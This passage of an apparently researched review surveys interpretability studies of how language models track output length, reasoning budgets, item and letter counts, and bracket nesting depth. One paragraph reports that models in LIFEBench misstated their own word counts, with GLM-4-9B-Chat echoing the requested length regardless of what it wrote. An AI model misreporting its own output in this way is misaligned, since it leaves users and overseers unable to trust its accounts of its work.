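Adding the direction at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B with $\alpha = -8$ shortened the average GSM8K answer from 227 tokens to 155, and $\alpha = 8$ lengthened it to 283. It worked less well in earlier layers. At layer 8, adding a small positive amount made the answers shorter, and larger amounts made most of them run to the limit of 1,024 tokens. Merzouk and colleagues did not test random directions for comparison or measure whether the answers were still correct. They conclude that the direction can control length, but leave open whether the model uses it during normal generation.

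Sheng and colleagues built their steering vector by subtracting the average activations for the easiest questions from those for harder ones. Subtracting the vector from a model's activations shortened the reasoning and generally lowered accuracy, but didn't change the length of the final answer. Adding it could raise accuracy a little, and one 14-billion-parameter model improved from 61 to 67 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The vector works partly by changing the score of the marker that ends the reasoning. These results show that something related to difficulty affects how long the model reasons. However, a model that represented a question as harder would reason for longer even if it didn't represent an intended length.

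The vector that Eisenstadt and colleagues used, $\theta$, acts later still. In one example, the original model was still checking its work after 2,048 tokens, while the steered model reached the correct answer in 806. They added $\theta$ after the last attention layer, close to the final matrix $U$ that produces the token scores. If we ignore normalisation, the new scores are

$$U(h + \alpha\theta) = Uh + \alpha U\theta.$$

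The second term is the same at every position, so steering raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others by fixed amounts, perhaps favouring words that are common near the end of a solution. Favouring those words would shorten the reasoning whether or not the model tracks its progress.

A model can produce longer output without doing more reasoning. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) describes steering a model towards or away from activations associated with finishing. Moderate steering changed the output length with little effect on accuracy, but strong steering made the model repeat the same steps in a loop. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (Moon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that attention is critical to output length and that scaling particular hidden units adjusts it.

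An experiment showing that a model plans its output length would need to change only the length information, before the model starts writing, and find that the output ends at the new length. The patches at "-word" and at closing backticks come close. They show that the model stores a target at an early token and uses it later, but the text had supplied that target. Merzouk and colleagues steered at every token, so their result is consistent with either a running estimate or a plan.

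### Budgets stated in the prompt

Developers often tell a model how many tokens it may use. A separate program counts the tokens and inserts the total into the model's context as text. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, the prompt for Grok-4.5 gives a total of 1,041,660 tokens for a budget of five dollars, and the program reports the remainder at each step. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses a similar prompt and adds an instruction to state how many tokens the next step will take. These reports show the model how much it has used so far, but it gets none within a step and has to keep track of length on its own.

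Small open models follow these budgets only loosely. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3-8B was given a limit on its reasoning for GSM8K questions. It used an average of 433 tokens with a budget of 256, and 735 with a budget of 1,024, so quadrupling the budget produced only 70 per cent more text. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, also drifted towards a length that depended on the problem. Accuracy hardly changed with the budget. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better, but these results don't show by how much.

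Developers enforce strict limits from outside the model. The program described in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) counts the reasoning tokens and, once they reach the budget, sets the score of every token except the end-of-reasoning marker to minus infinity. This forces the model to stop reasoning, regardless of its own estimate of how much is left to write. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) found that forcing the switch to the answer gave more direct control than an instruction in the prompt, although the best budget differed between models and tasks.

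Models are also unreliable at reporting how much they have written. *LIFEBench* (2025) asked models to write to a set length and then report their own word count. They typically exceeded short targets while reporting too few words, and fell short of long targets while reporting too many. One model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, reported the requested number even when it had written more or fewer words. Reasoning models could check and rewrite a draft before answering, which helped somewhat with short targets but not with long ones.

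## How many times an item has occurred

Models that misjudge the length of their own answers also miscount the items in short lists. Counting is difficult partly because attention returns proportions, not totals. Suppose a list contains "apple" nine times and "banana" once, and a head spreads its attention evenly over the ten words. If its value is 1 for "apple" and 0 for "banana", the head returns 0.9. It also returns 0.9 for 90 apples and ten bananas. To get the count of nine, the model must multiply 0.9 by an estimate of the list's length. If that estimate is 11 instead of ten, the result is 9.9, which rounds to ten.

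*Transformers need glasses!* (2024) derives the same limit for binary strings, where the attention output depends on the ratio of zeros to ones. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case. If a transformer layer has no position information, writing a text twice doesn't change the layer's output, although every count doubles. A position code that marks only the last token removes this obstacle.

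### Counting by averaging or by matching

Yehudai and colleagues studied two ways for a one-layer transformer to count how many times the last word of a text has occurred. In the method they call a histogram, every word in the vocabulary has its own axis. An attention head averages the word vectors over the text, which gives the proportion of each word. For nine apples and one banana, the average is 0.9 on the apple axis and 0.1 on the banana axis. An MLP then picks out the entry for the last word.

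The histogram needs at least as many dimensions, $d$, as the vocabulary has words, $m$. With fewer dimensions, the word vectors overlap. In two dimensions, for example, "apple" could be (1, 0), "banana" (0, 1) and "cherry" (0.6, 0.8). Five cherries would add 3 to the total on the apple axis, the same as three apples. Yehudai and colleagues prove that when $m$ is at least $2d$, some texts of $n$ tokens produce an error of at least order $\sqrt{n}$.

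Counting by matching needs far fewer dimensions. The head attends only to copies of the word being counted, so each of the $c$ copies gets a weight of $1/c$. If the last copy carries a special mark, the head can return $1/c$, and the MLP converts this to $c$. As with token position, large counts are hard to tell apart, and Yehudai and colleagues prove that the MLP's width must grow in proportion to the length of the text. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) gives each word a binary code in a related solution, so ten digits are enough for 1,000 words. The head divides its attention between the matching words and a start token, whose share shrinks as the count rises.

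For transformers with any number of layers, Yehudai and colleagues prove that some text of $N + 1$ tokens produces an error of at least

$$\frac{N}{2} - \frac{C}{m^{1/d} - 1},$$

where $C$ grows with the size of the weights and embeddings. This is a severe limit for a model with few dimensions and a large vocabulary, but a weak one for current language models. Qwen3-8B has 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, which makes $m^{1/d} - 1$ about 0.003. Even if $C$ were only 1, the formula would not guarantee any error in a text of fewer than about 690 tokens. It therefore can't explain why a model miscounts ten apples. Overlapping word vectors can't explain that either, since the list contains only one word.

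Finding how often the most frequent word occurs is harder, because the model in effect has to count every word at once. Yehudai and colleagues prove that in a one-layer transformer, the product of the number of dimensions, heads and bits of precision must grow at least as fast as the vocabulary size or the text length, whichever is smaller. Their proof uses a text split into two halves, with no word repeated within either half. The highest count is 2 if the halves share a word and 1 if they don't, so attention has to carry enough information about one half to check it against the other. The proof doesn't extend to deeper transformers, because they can spread this information over all the token positions.

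The researchers then trained small transformers to report how often every word occurred in random sequences of 50 to 200 tokens. The models had 16, 32 or 64 dimensions and vocabularies of 16 to 512 words. Their error, as a fraction of the average count, rose steadily with vocabulary size. Once the vocabulary was well above the number of dimensions, the models did no better than guessing the average count for every word. Extra layers and heads raised the vocabulary size at which this happened but didn't prevent it. Asking for every count at once favours the histogram method, so counting a single word might be easier for the same models.

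Four pretrained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters answered questions about a single item. Their errors grew with sequence length, and they grew much faster in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 than in Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5. Yehudai and colleagues attribute the difference to the code, mathematics and synthetic logic problems in the training data of Qwen and Phi, but the models differ in other ways too.

### Ten apples

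Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small open models how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats the word ten times. Other prompts separated the words with commas, replaced one "apple" with "banana", or asked how many words were in a list of ten different words. The table shows the models' answers.

| Model | Ten apples | Ten apples with commas | Nine apples and a banana | Ten different words |
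|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

Venkatesh ran each test ten times and got the same answer every time. This is expected when a model always picks its most likely token, so each result still rests on a single prompt. The two larger Qwen models count ten apples correctly, but no model answers 9 when one of the ten words is "banana". Qwen2.5-3B answers 10, which is the length of the list, and it answers 0 if the list contains only bananas. It may be checking that the list contains apples and then reporting the list's length.

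According to Venkatesh, the three models that miscount ten apples hold the right count internally, but a late MLP overwrites it. Venkatesh tested the first part of this claim with linear probes, using 13 prompts with 3 to 15 apples and recording the residual stream at the last token of each. Each probe was trained on 12 prompts and tested on the remaining one. In Llama-3.2-1B, $R^2$ was above 0.99 at every layer after the embeddings, including those where the model settles on 8.

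These prompts don't separate the count from token position. Each apple is one token, so every extra apple moves the last token one place further from the start. If the rest of the prompt takes up $k$ tokens, the count is the last token's position minus $k$, and a probe that reads position will predict the count perfectly. Holding out one prompt at a time doesn't rule this out, because the probe is still trained on the positions next to the missing one.

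Venkatesh reports no test that varies count and position independently. They also vary together in a second set of probes, for lists of different words. Those probes made larger errors in the middle and later layers of Llama-3.2-1B, which Venkatesh takes as a sign that the model encodes the number of repeated words more precisely. But each longer list of different words also introduces a new word, which changes the activations for reasons unrelated to length. A better test would keep the list at ten words and vary how many are apples. For nine apples and a banana, a probe that relies on position would still predict ten.

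### The late MLP

The evidence about where the wrong number arises is more direct. Venkatesh used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show which tokens score highest at that point. In Llama-3.2-1B, the highest-scoring number was 12 before the MLP in layer 14 of 16 and 8 after it. In the other two failing models, the wrong answer also became fixed at a late MLP, between 85 and 93 per cent of the way through the network.

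In Llama-3.2-1B, this MLP doesn't seem to overwrite a correct count. Before the MLP, the leading number was 12 for every list length tested from 8 to 15, so the part of the activation that affects the answer didn't track the count over that range. Setting the MLP's output to zero didn't correct the answers either. With 10 apples the model still answered 8, and with 12 or 15 apples its answer changed from 8 to 16.

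Venkatesh's explanation fits Llama-3.2-3B better. When Venkatesh replaced the output of the layer-26 MLP with its average over lists of different words, the model answered 8, 9, 11, 11 and 13 for lists of 8 to 12 apples. Three answers are correct and the other two are off by one. With the MLP intact, the model answers 14 for 10, 11 and 12 apples. The rest of the network therefore holds a fairly good estimate of the list's length, and the MLP distorts that estimate.

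In the same model, putting commas, line breaks or vertical bars between the words restored the correct answer, and the MLP then favoured 10 over 14. Separators add tokens without adding apples, so the model's answer can't just be the number of tokens. No separator helped Llama-3.2-1B. Venkatesh gives conflicting results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, reporting in one place that commas corrected the answer and in another that no separator did.

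The errors also depend on the wording. Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, 10, 8, 10 and 8 when asked about the same ten apples in five different ways. Llama-3.2-1B correctly counted ten copies of "0" or "1", but answered 8 for ten copies of "cat" or "the".

### Separating the count from position

Larger models make similar errors on lists without repeats. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. All but one, a reasoning model, were asked to give the number of items without any working. On lists of common words, accuracy ranged from 30 per cent for OLMo 2 32B to 86 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B. The models failed in different ways. Qwen2.5-32B was right on all 20 lists of ten common words but only one of the 20 lists of eleven, for which it usually answered 12. Llama-3.1-70B's answers were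 too low.

On lists that a model had miscounted, a probe at the last layer still recovered the true count 85 to 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent with shuffled labels. But Ait Hou and colleagues trained these probes on common words, most of which are single tokens, so the count again rises with position and the probe could be reading either. When they trained a probe on lists of up to ten items, it predicted about ten for every list of 11 to 15, so the values it reads don't continue along a straight line.

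The models' answers give better evidence that they count items. Some lists included a two-word phrase such as "new york", so they had one more word than items. When the number of items was even, Qwen2.5-32B gave that number 65 to 78 per cent of the time and the number of words at most 12.5 per cent of the time. Lists with an odd number of items are less informative because the model prefers even answers. With 11 items and 12 words, it answered 12 in 85 per cent of cases, but it also usually answers 12 for 11 single words. All seven models were more accurate on lists of random strings than on lists of common words, although the longest random-string lists took up about four times as many tokens. Token position alone would not produce these results, but they don't establish that the probe and the model's answer depend on the same internal quantity.

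A late MLP contributes to some of these errors, but it does more than block the right answer. When Ait Hou and colleagues multiplied the output of one late MLP by −0.5, they corrected 20 to 25 per cent of the errors on lists of 11, 13 and 15 common words in two Qwen models, but only about 5 per cent in Gemma 2 27B. Across a wider set of lists, the same change in Qwen2.5-32B corrected 84 answers and made 182 correct answers wrong.

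Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, designed prompts that separate the count from position. The prompts ask for the number of cats in a passage, and Garcia independently varied the number of cats, the number of other animals, the length of the passage and the spacing. A probe on Qwen3-8B predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.997. However, Garcia located every mention of the animal and gave the probe the average of the activations there, whereas the model has to answer from the last token.

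Garcia next retrained only the rows of the final matrix that score the digits 1 to 9, which amounts to fitting a linear probe to the last token. Accuracy at choosing the right digit rose from 14 to 61 per cent, so the last token holds some information about the count, but apparently less than the mentions do. In ordinary text generation, the retrained rows produced no correct answers. Training small additions to the query and value matrices of the attention layers raised accuracy in generation from 7 to 83 per cent, which suggests that part of the problem lies in moving the count to where the model uses it.

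Garcia attributes the failure to geometry, because the directions that encode the count are almost at right angles to those that produce digits (the cosine between them is at most 0.032). But the angle alone doesn't identify a fault. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, and later layers can turn one direction into another.

### Letters inside tokens

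To count the r's in "strawberry", a model has to recover the spelling of a word that it receives as one or more integers. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 such questions, with answers split equally among 1, 2 and 3. Random guessing would get 33 per cent right, and most models did little better. Versions trained to follow instructions reached about 40 per cent. The Qwen and Gemma models without that training answered "1" most of the time, whatever the word.

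Probes did much better than the models' answers. Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each letter and tested it on words it had not seen. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy in the early layers was above 90 per cent for the letters within a single token. It was above 80 per cent at the last token of the word and below 80 per cent at the last token of the prompt. Long words tend to contain more of any given letter, so word length may account for part of the probes' success. The fall in accuracy between the word and the end of the prompt agrees with Garcia's finding that some of the count is lost on the way.

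Datta and colleagues conclude that the last layers actively suppress the right answer. Using the logit lens, they found that the final layer of Qwen2.5-3B increased the probability of the model's usual answer by about 30 per cent. In Llama-3.2-3B the increase was about 7 per cent. But they measured this only on questions the models got wrong. Suppose a model's last layer always makes "1" more likely. It will seem to suppress the right answer when a word contains the letter two or three times, and to promote it when the letter appears once. The measurement shows where the model settles on its usual answer, but not that the layer suppresses the correct count in response to it.

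Increasing the models' size from about 3 billion to 9 billion parameters didn't improve the results. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites two earlier studies that found explicit reasoning, rather than scale or fine-tuning, reliably makes models count letters correctly.

### Counting in writing

Written reasoning could help in two ways. It might let the model express a count it already holds, or it might produce a count that didn't exist before. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) calls the second possibility the construction hypothesis.

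Dividing a list into parts also makes counting easier in principle. With 30 items in three groups of ten, a model only has to count to ten and add three numbers. According to *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), Hasani and colleagues studied how models combine such partial counts when the prompt divides the input. Venkatesh credits that study with showing that the number of layers limits how far a model can count.

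Shan and colleagues hid 1 to 20 short records about cities in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked models how many records there were. They tested 12 open models or pairs of related models, comparing direct answers with answers given after written reasoning. On the shortest passages, the median accuracy of direct answers was 100 per cent for three records, 30 per cent for ten and zero for twenty. Across all counts and lengths, reasoning improved accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. The table gives the accuracy of four models on passages with five records, with each figure based on 30 passages.

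| Model | 1,000 tokens, direct | 1,000 tokens, reasoning | 20,000 tokens, direct | 20,000 tokens, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 37% | 100% | 33% | 43% |
| Nemotron-v2-9B | 40% | 100% | 3% | 33% |
| Nemotron-3-4B | 47% | 97% | 13% | 73% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 73% | 97% | 17% | 70% |

Reasoning becomes less reliable with long passages and many records because the model has to find every record. If a passage has 20 records and the model has a 1 per cent chance of missing each one, it will find them all about 82 per cent of the time. With a 5 per cent chance, this falls to 36 per cent. These evaluations don't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do considerably better.

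Reasoning also helps less if the model doesn't use it to go through the items. When Ait Hou and colleagues told three models to list the items before giving a number, accuracy on lists of 10 to 15 items rose to at least 97 per cent. But R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which reasons before every answer, was right on only 45 per cent of the lists of common words under the ordinary instruction. The researchers did not test it with the listing instruction. Listing can also introduce errors. Gemma 2 sometimes inserted items that weren't in the sequence when Yehudai and colleagues asked it to reason step by step.

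### What the model reads from its own list

When a model answers directly, attention heads at the last token spread their attention over many records. Shan and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B in detail and found that the most active of these heads covered about 80 per cent of the records. Removing these heads changed the answers by an average of 55 per cent of the true count in Qwen and 25 per cent in Gemma. Removing random heads from the same layers changed the answers by 4 and 6 per cent.

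A linear probe on the activations at the end of each record predicted the record's number (first, second, third and so on) with an $R^2$ of 0.91 in Qwen and 0.83 in Gemma. Position could again explain part of the fit, because records with higher numbers come later in the text. The activations for different numbers also overlapped, and a classifier that chose the nearest average activation found the right number for only 46 per cent of records in Qwen and 40 per cent in Gemma. Moving the activations along the probe's direction didn't reliably change the answer as intended, but this test used only ten prompts for each model.

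When the model reasons, it writes out the records one at a time, and some heads attend mainly to the next record in the passage. In Qwen, the nearest-average classifier then identified an item's number in the written list 98 per cent of the time. The model numbered the items in the lists used for this comparison, so the activations may just reflect the number it had written.

The final answer comes mostly from the written list. Zeroing the activations at the original records after the model had finished its list left accuracy unchanged, at 97 per cent in Qwen and 70 per cent in Gemma. Zeroing those at the written list lowered accuracy to 1 per cent in Qwen and 15 per cent in Gemma. This supports the construction hypothesis for long passages, since the model depends on the list it has written even though the original records are still in the prompt.

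Shan and colleagues also looked for an internal counter in lists without numbers. They copied the activations from one list item to the item before it, for example from the sixth to the fifth. If the activations encode how far the model has got, it should skip the sixth item and write the seventh next. Qwen did this in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21. When the researchers instead put back each item's own activations, Qwen never skipped an item and Gemma did so in two trials.

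The copied activations contain the city's name as well as any count, as Shan and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the sixth record is about Lima and the seventh about Oslo. A model that finds Lima in the passage and moves on to the next record will write "Oslo" without having counted to six. Copying activations from the sixth item of a list of cities that aren't in the passage would help distinguish counting from searching by name. A model that used a counter should still write "Oslo", while one that searched for the copied city name would not find it.

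## How deeply brackets are nested

The nesting depth of brackets is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so it can go down as well as up, unlike a count of items in a list. In "(()(", for example, the depth after each character is 1, 2, 1 and 2.

Much of the research on depth uses Dyck languages, which are sets of strings containing only correctly matched brackets. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, write $\mathrm{Dyck}_k$ for the language with $k$ types of bracket. For example, "[()]" belongs to $\mathrm{Dyck}_2$, while "([)]" does not. Dyck languages matter beyond bracket matching because Chomsky and Schützenberger proved that any context-free language (roughly, any language whose phrases nest inside one another) can be built from a Dyck language with two simple operations.

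### Why several bracket types need more than a counter

A program needs only a counter to check whether brackets of a single type are balanced. It adds 1 for each opening bracket and subtracts 1 for each closing one. The string is balanced if the counter never falls below zero and ends at zero.

With two types of bracket, a separate counter for each is not enough. "([" and "[(" both have one open bracket of each type, but the only bracket that can close next is "]" in the first string and ")" in the second. The program has to store the order in which the brackets opened. Programmers usually do this with a stack, a list where each opening bracket is added to the top and each closing bracket removes the top one. The depth is the number of brackets on the stack.

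Attention lets a transformer look back at every earlier bracket. The model has no stack, but it can use the text as its memory if it can find the last bracket still open.

### Depth from an average

Yao and colleagues designed a two-layer transformer that finds this bracket using depth. In the first layer, a head attends evenly to all the tokens so far, with a value of +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. For "(()(" it returns

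$$\frac{1 + 1 - 1 + 1}{4} = 0.5.$$

As in counting apples, the model has to multiply this proportion by the length of the text (4) to get the depth (2).

This method is fragile in long strings. At position $n$, one extra level of depth changes the average by only $1/n$, so a depth of 2 gives 0.5 at position 4 and 0.005 at position 400. Suppose the head gives closing brackets 1 per cent too much weight. For "(()(" the estimated depth is still 1.99. But for a string with 201 opening and 199 closing brackets, the weighted sum is $201 - 1.01 \times 199 = 0.01$, so the estimated depth is almost zero instead of 2.

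The average also ignores bracket type, since it is 1 for both "([" and "[(". Yao and colleagues' second layer recovers the type. First, an MLP and a normalisation step convert each depth $d$ into a direction in two dimensions,

$$\mathbf{d} = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta), \qquad \theta = \arctan\left(\frac{d}{D + 2 - d}\right),$$

where $D$ is the greatest depth allowed. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the depths are equal and less than 1 otherwise. A head in the second layer then scores each earlier token $j$ from the current position $i$:

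$$\text{score} = 20D^2\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j) + \frac{j}{n} + 2o_j$$

Here $o_j$ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. The highest score goes to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. With $D = 2$, the scores at the end of "([]" are as follows.

| Token | Depth | Depth term | Position term | Opening term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 1 | 80 | 0.33 | 2 | 82.3 |
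| [ | 2 | 71.6 | 0.67 | 2 | 74.2 |
| ] | 1 | 80 | 1 | 0 | 81 |

The head selects "(", so the next closing bracket must be ")". The construction assumes that all the attention goes to the highest score. With an ordinary softmax, "(" would get only about four times as much attention as "]", so a real head would need larger weights to separate them.

### What the proofs rule out

Before this construction appeared, Hahn (2019) had proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that transformers are limited in how well they can process nested brackets. His strongest result concerns hard attention, in which each head attends only to the token with the highest score. He assumed that the number of layers and heads stays constant as strings get longer, but made no assumptions about the MLPs or the size of the weights. For any such transformer, some of the brackets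 in a long string can be set so that the output depends on only a limited number of the others. The brackets that don't affect the output can still determine whether the string is balanced, so the transformer must get some strings wrong, even with only one type of bracket.

For ordinary soft attention, Hahn proved a weaker limit. If the weights are fixed and every operation is smooth, changing one earlier symbol in a string of length $n$ changes the final activation by at most a constant divided by $n$. In a long string, replacing a "(" with "[" may change the correct next bracket from ")" to "]", but the model's probabilities will hardly change, so it can't give the correct bracket a high probability in both cases. When the type of the next bracket depends on a distant symbol, the probabilities for the two types approach 50 per cent each, giving a loss of about 0.69 ($\ln 2$) on each such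 prediction.

This limits the model's confidence rather than its accuracy, because a model that assigns the right bracket a probability of 50.1 per cent still ranks it first. Hahn explains that proving equally strong limits on the accuracy of soft attention would settle a major open problem in computational complexity.

Yao and colleagues avoided the limit for hard attention by restricting the nesting depth. They proved that a hard-attention transformer with $D + 1$ layers can recognise any string in $\mathrm{Dyck}_{k,D}$, the set of strings in $\mathrm{Dyck}_k$ nested at most $D$ deep. Each layer cancels the innermost pairs that remain. In "([])", the first layer cancels "[]", the second cancels "()", and the third checks that nothing is left. The restriction is reasonable for ordinary language, since people rarely nest clauses in the middle of other clauses more than three deep.

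Their two-layer soft-attention design also requires a depth limit in its main version. It avoids Hahn's limit on confidence because normalisation can magnify a difference that shrinks as $1/n$, which violates his smoothness assumption. Both designs mark position $i$ with $i/n$, so the length of the string must be known in advance. They also need numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the length. For hard attention, Yao and colleagues proved that this growth is unavoidable even at a maximum depth of 2.

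Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, also used normalisation to answer Hahn. They studied two simpler problems, deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s and whether it starts with a 1. They constructed transformers that solve both perfectly, and used normalisation to bring the loss as close to zero as desired. Their result shows that a transformer can give the correct answer a probability close to 1 even when that answer depends on a single symbol. They did not construct a network for brackets.

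These proofs show which networks can exist, but not which ones training will produce. Yao and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of up to 700 brackets, with eight bracket types and a maximum depth of 10, then tested them on strings of up to 1,400. With two or more layers, all the models predicted closing brackets almost perfectly at the lengths used in training. On longer strings, only the models that received each position $i$ as a single number, $i/6000$, remained almost perfect. Models with learned or sinusoidal position vectors got worse because they had not been trained on positions beyond 700.

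### Equally accurate networks with different attention

In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) found attention patterns that looked like a stack. In the second layer, tokens often attended to the most recent bracket still open, as in Yao and colleagues' design. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue that such patterns are not typical and that a network can solve the task without them.

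In an extreme case, the second layer attends evenly to every token. Suppose the first layer has labelled each bracket with its type and depth, and each closing bracket's value is the negative of its opening bracket's value. In "([](", the values of "[" and "]" cancel. The sum then contains only "(" at depth 1 and "(" at depth 2, and an MLP can read off the deeper one. Wen and colleagues proved that a network with even attention can solve the task at any length if the text opens with a start token. Without this token, an even average would be the same for "((" and "((((". Ebrahimi and colleagues also found that a start token helped. On long strings with two bracket types, the network with the token reached 59 per cent accuracy, while the network without it failed completely.

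Wen and colleagues call this cancellation the balance condition. For two-layer networks whose first layer outputs only each bracket's type and depth, they proved that the condition is essentially necessary and sufficient for optimal predictions at every length. Many different attention patterns satisfy it.

To see which attention patterns training produces, the researchers trained two-layer transformers with one head on short strings with two bracket types and a maximum depth of 4. All of them predicted closing brackets with at least 97 per cent accuracy. The researchers compared the attention patterns of 40 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. On one test string, the average squared difference between two networks was 2.20 with a position code and 2.27 without one. For random attention patterns it was 2.85, so the trained networks' patterns differed almost as much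 as random ones. When the researchers fixed the first layer to output only bracket type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24, which suggests that much of the variation arises when the first layer is left unconstrained.

A single attention map is therefore weak evidence of how a network tracks depth. Evenly spread attention may still encode the full depth, and a stack-like pattern in one network doesn't show that another network works the same way. Similarly, Wen and colleagues proved that two networks can share any chosen weight matrix and still compute different functions. The attention link between matching brackets that Sharma and colleagues found essential in their networks might matter less in a network trained from different starting weights.

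The trained networks did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. Wen and colleagues used the balance condition to improve accuracy on long strings. They added a penalty for changing a prediction when extra matched pairs appeared at the start of the string.

### A depth circuit in a small code model

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI found a simpler version of the averaging method in a model trained on Python code. They forced most of the model's weights to be zero (about 999 in 1,000 in their sparsest models), so that each part had few connections and was easier to follow. They then looked for the smallest set of parts that could choose between "]" for a flat list and "]]" for a nested one.

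The model makes this choice in three steps:

1. The embedding of "[" marks the token as an opening bracket.
2. A head in layer 2 attends almost evenly to the text and writes the average of these marks to one entry of the residual stream.
3. A head in layer 4 uses this entry as its query. If the value is low, the head's attention goes to a sink. If it is high, the head attends to the text and raises the score of "]]".

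The circuit as described has no term for closing brackets and never multiplies by position, so it measures the proportion of opening brackets in the context rather than the depth. This leads to predictable errors. With 20 tokens of context, the proportion is 0.05 for a flat list with one "[" and 0.1 for a nested list with two. If the nested list grows until the context has 40 tokens, its proportion falls to 0.05, the same as the flat list's. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model wrongly predicted "]" in long nested lists. They could also make it predict "]]" after a flat list by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list.

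Ordinary models of similar ability, trained without the restriction on weights, also made the long-list error. They may therefore rely on a proportion too, but Gao and colleagues did not trace a bracket circuit in them. Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of equal ability, so the method is impractical for large models.

### Quotation marks and indentation

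Closing a quotation requires less memory than closing a bracket. In Gao and colleagues' task, the model only has to remember whether the string opened with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron in the first MLP responds to both marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined the quote-detecting neurons one weight at a time and linked some of these weights to particular contexts, such as strings in assignments and dictionaries.

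Gao and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary model represents the quotation type. They trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation type and used the maps to transfer that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

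They used the same method on a variable that tracks how a line of code should end. One entry in the sparse model is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with "if", "while" or "except", which end in a colon. Setting this entry to its typical value for a "while" line made the ordinary model more likely to put a colon after "return True", where a line break belongs. The effect was weaker than for quotation marks.

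Indentation in Python also shows how deeply a line is nested. One of Gao and colleagues' 20 test tasks was to predict the indentation after a "for" loop, but they did not analyse the circuit for this task by hand. It is unclear whether the model tracks indentation as a depth or copies the spaces from an earlier line and adds one level.

### Competing components in larger models

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied bracket errors in seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each prompt was a comment such as "#print the string 454" followed by unfinished code such as "print(str(str(454", which needs three closing brackets. The models' tokenizers have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so the model has to choose the token with the right number. All seven models were at least 99 per cent accurate when the answer was one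 or two brackets, but most failed at four.

| Model | Three brackets | Four brackets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% |

To find the source of the errors, Rai and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head and to the MLP neurons that strongly affect closing-bracket tokens. They counted a component as accurate at a given depth if it scored the correct token above the other three on at least 70 per cent of prompts. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads, 27 were accurate at just one depth, six at two depths, and one at all four. The last of these, L30H0, was right almost every time, while the full model averaged 96 per cent.

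No neuron was accurate at more than two depths. A neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by a number, to the residual stream. It can favour one set of tokens when that number is positive and another when it is negative. For one neuron in CodeLlama, the number averages −1.04 when the answer is one bracket and 1.29 when it is four. When the number is positive, the neuron favours both three and four brackets, so it can't raise one without raising the other. Rai and colleagues call this noisy promotion and found it in most components. Some components reliably raised the correct token, but none did so selectively.

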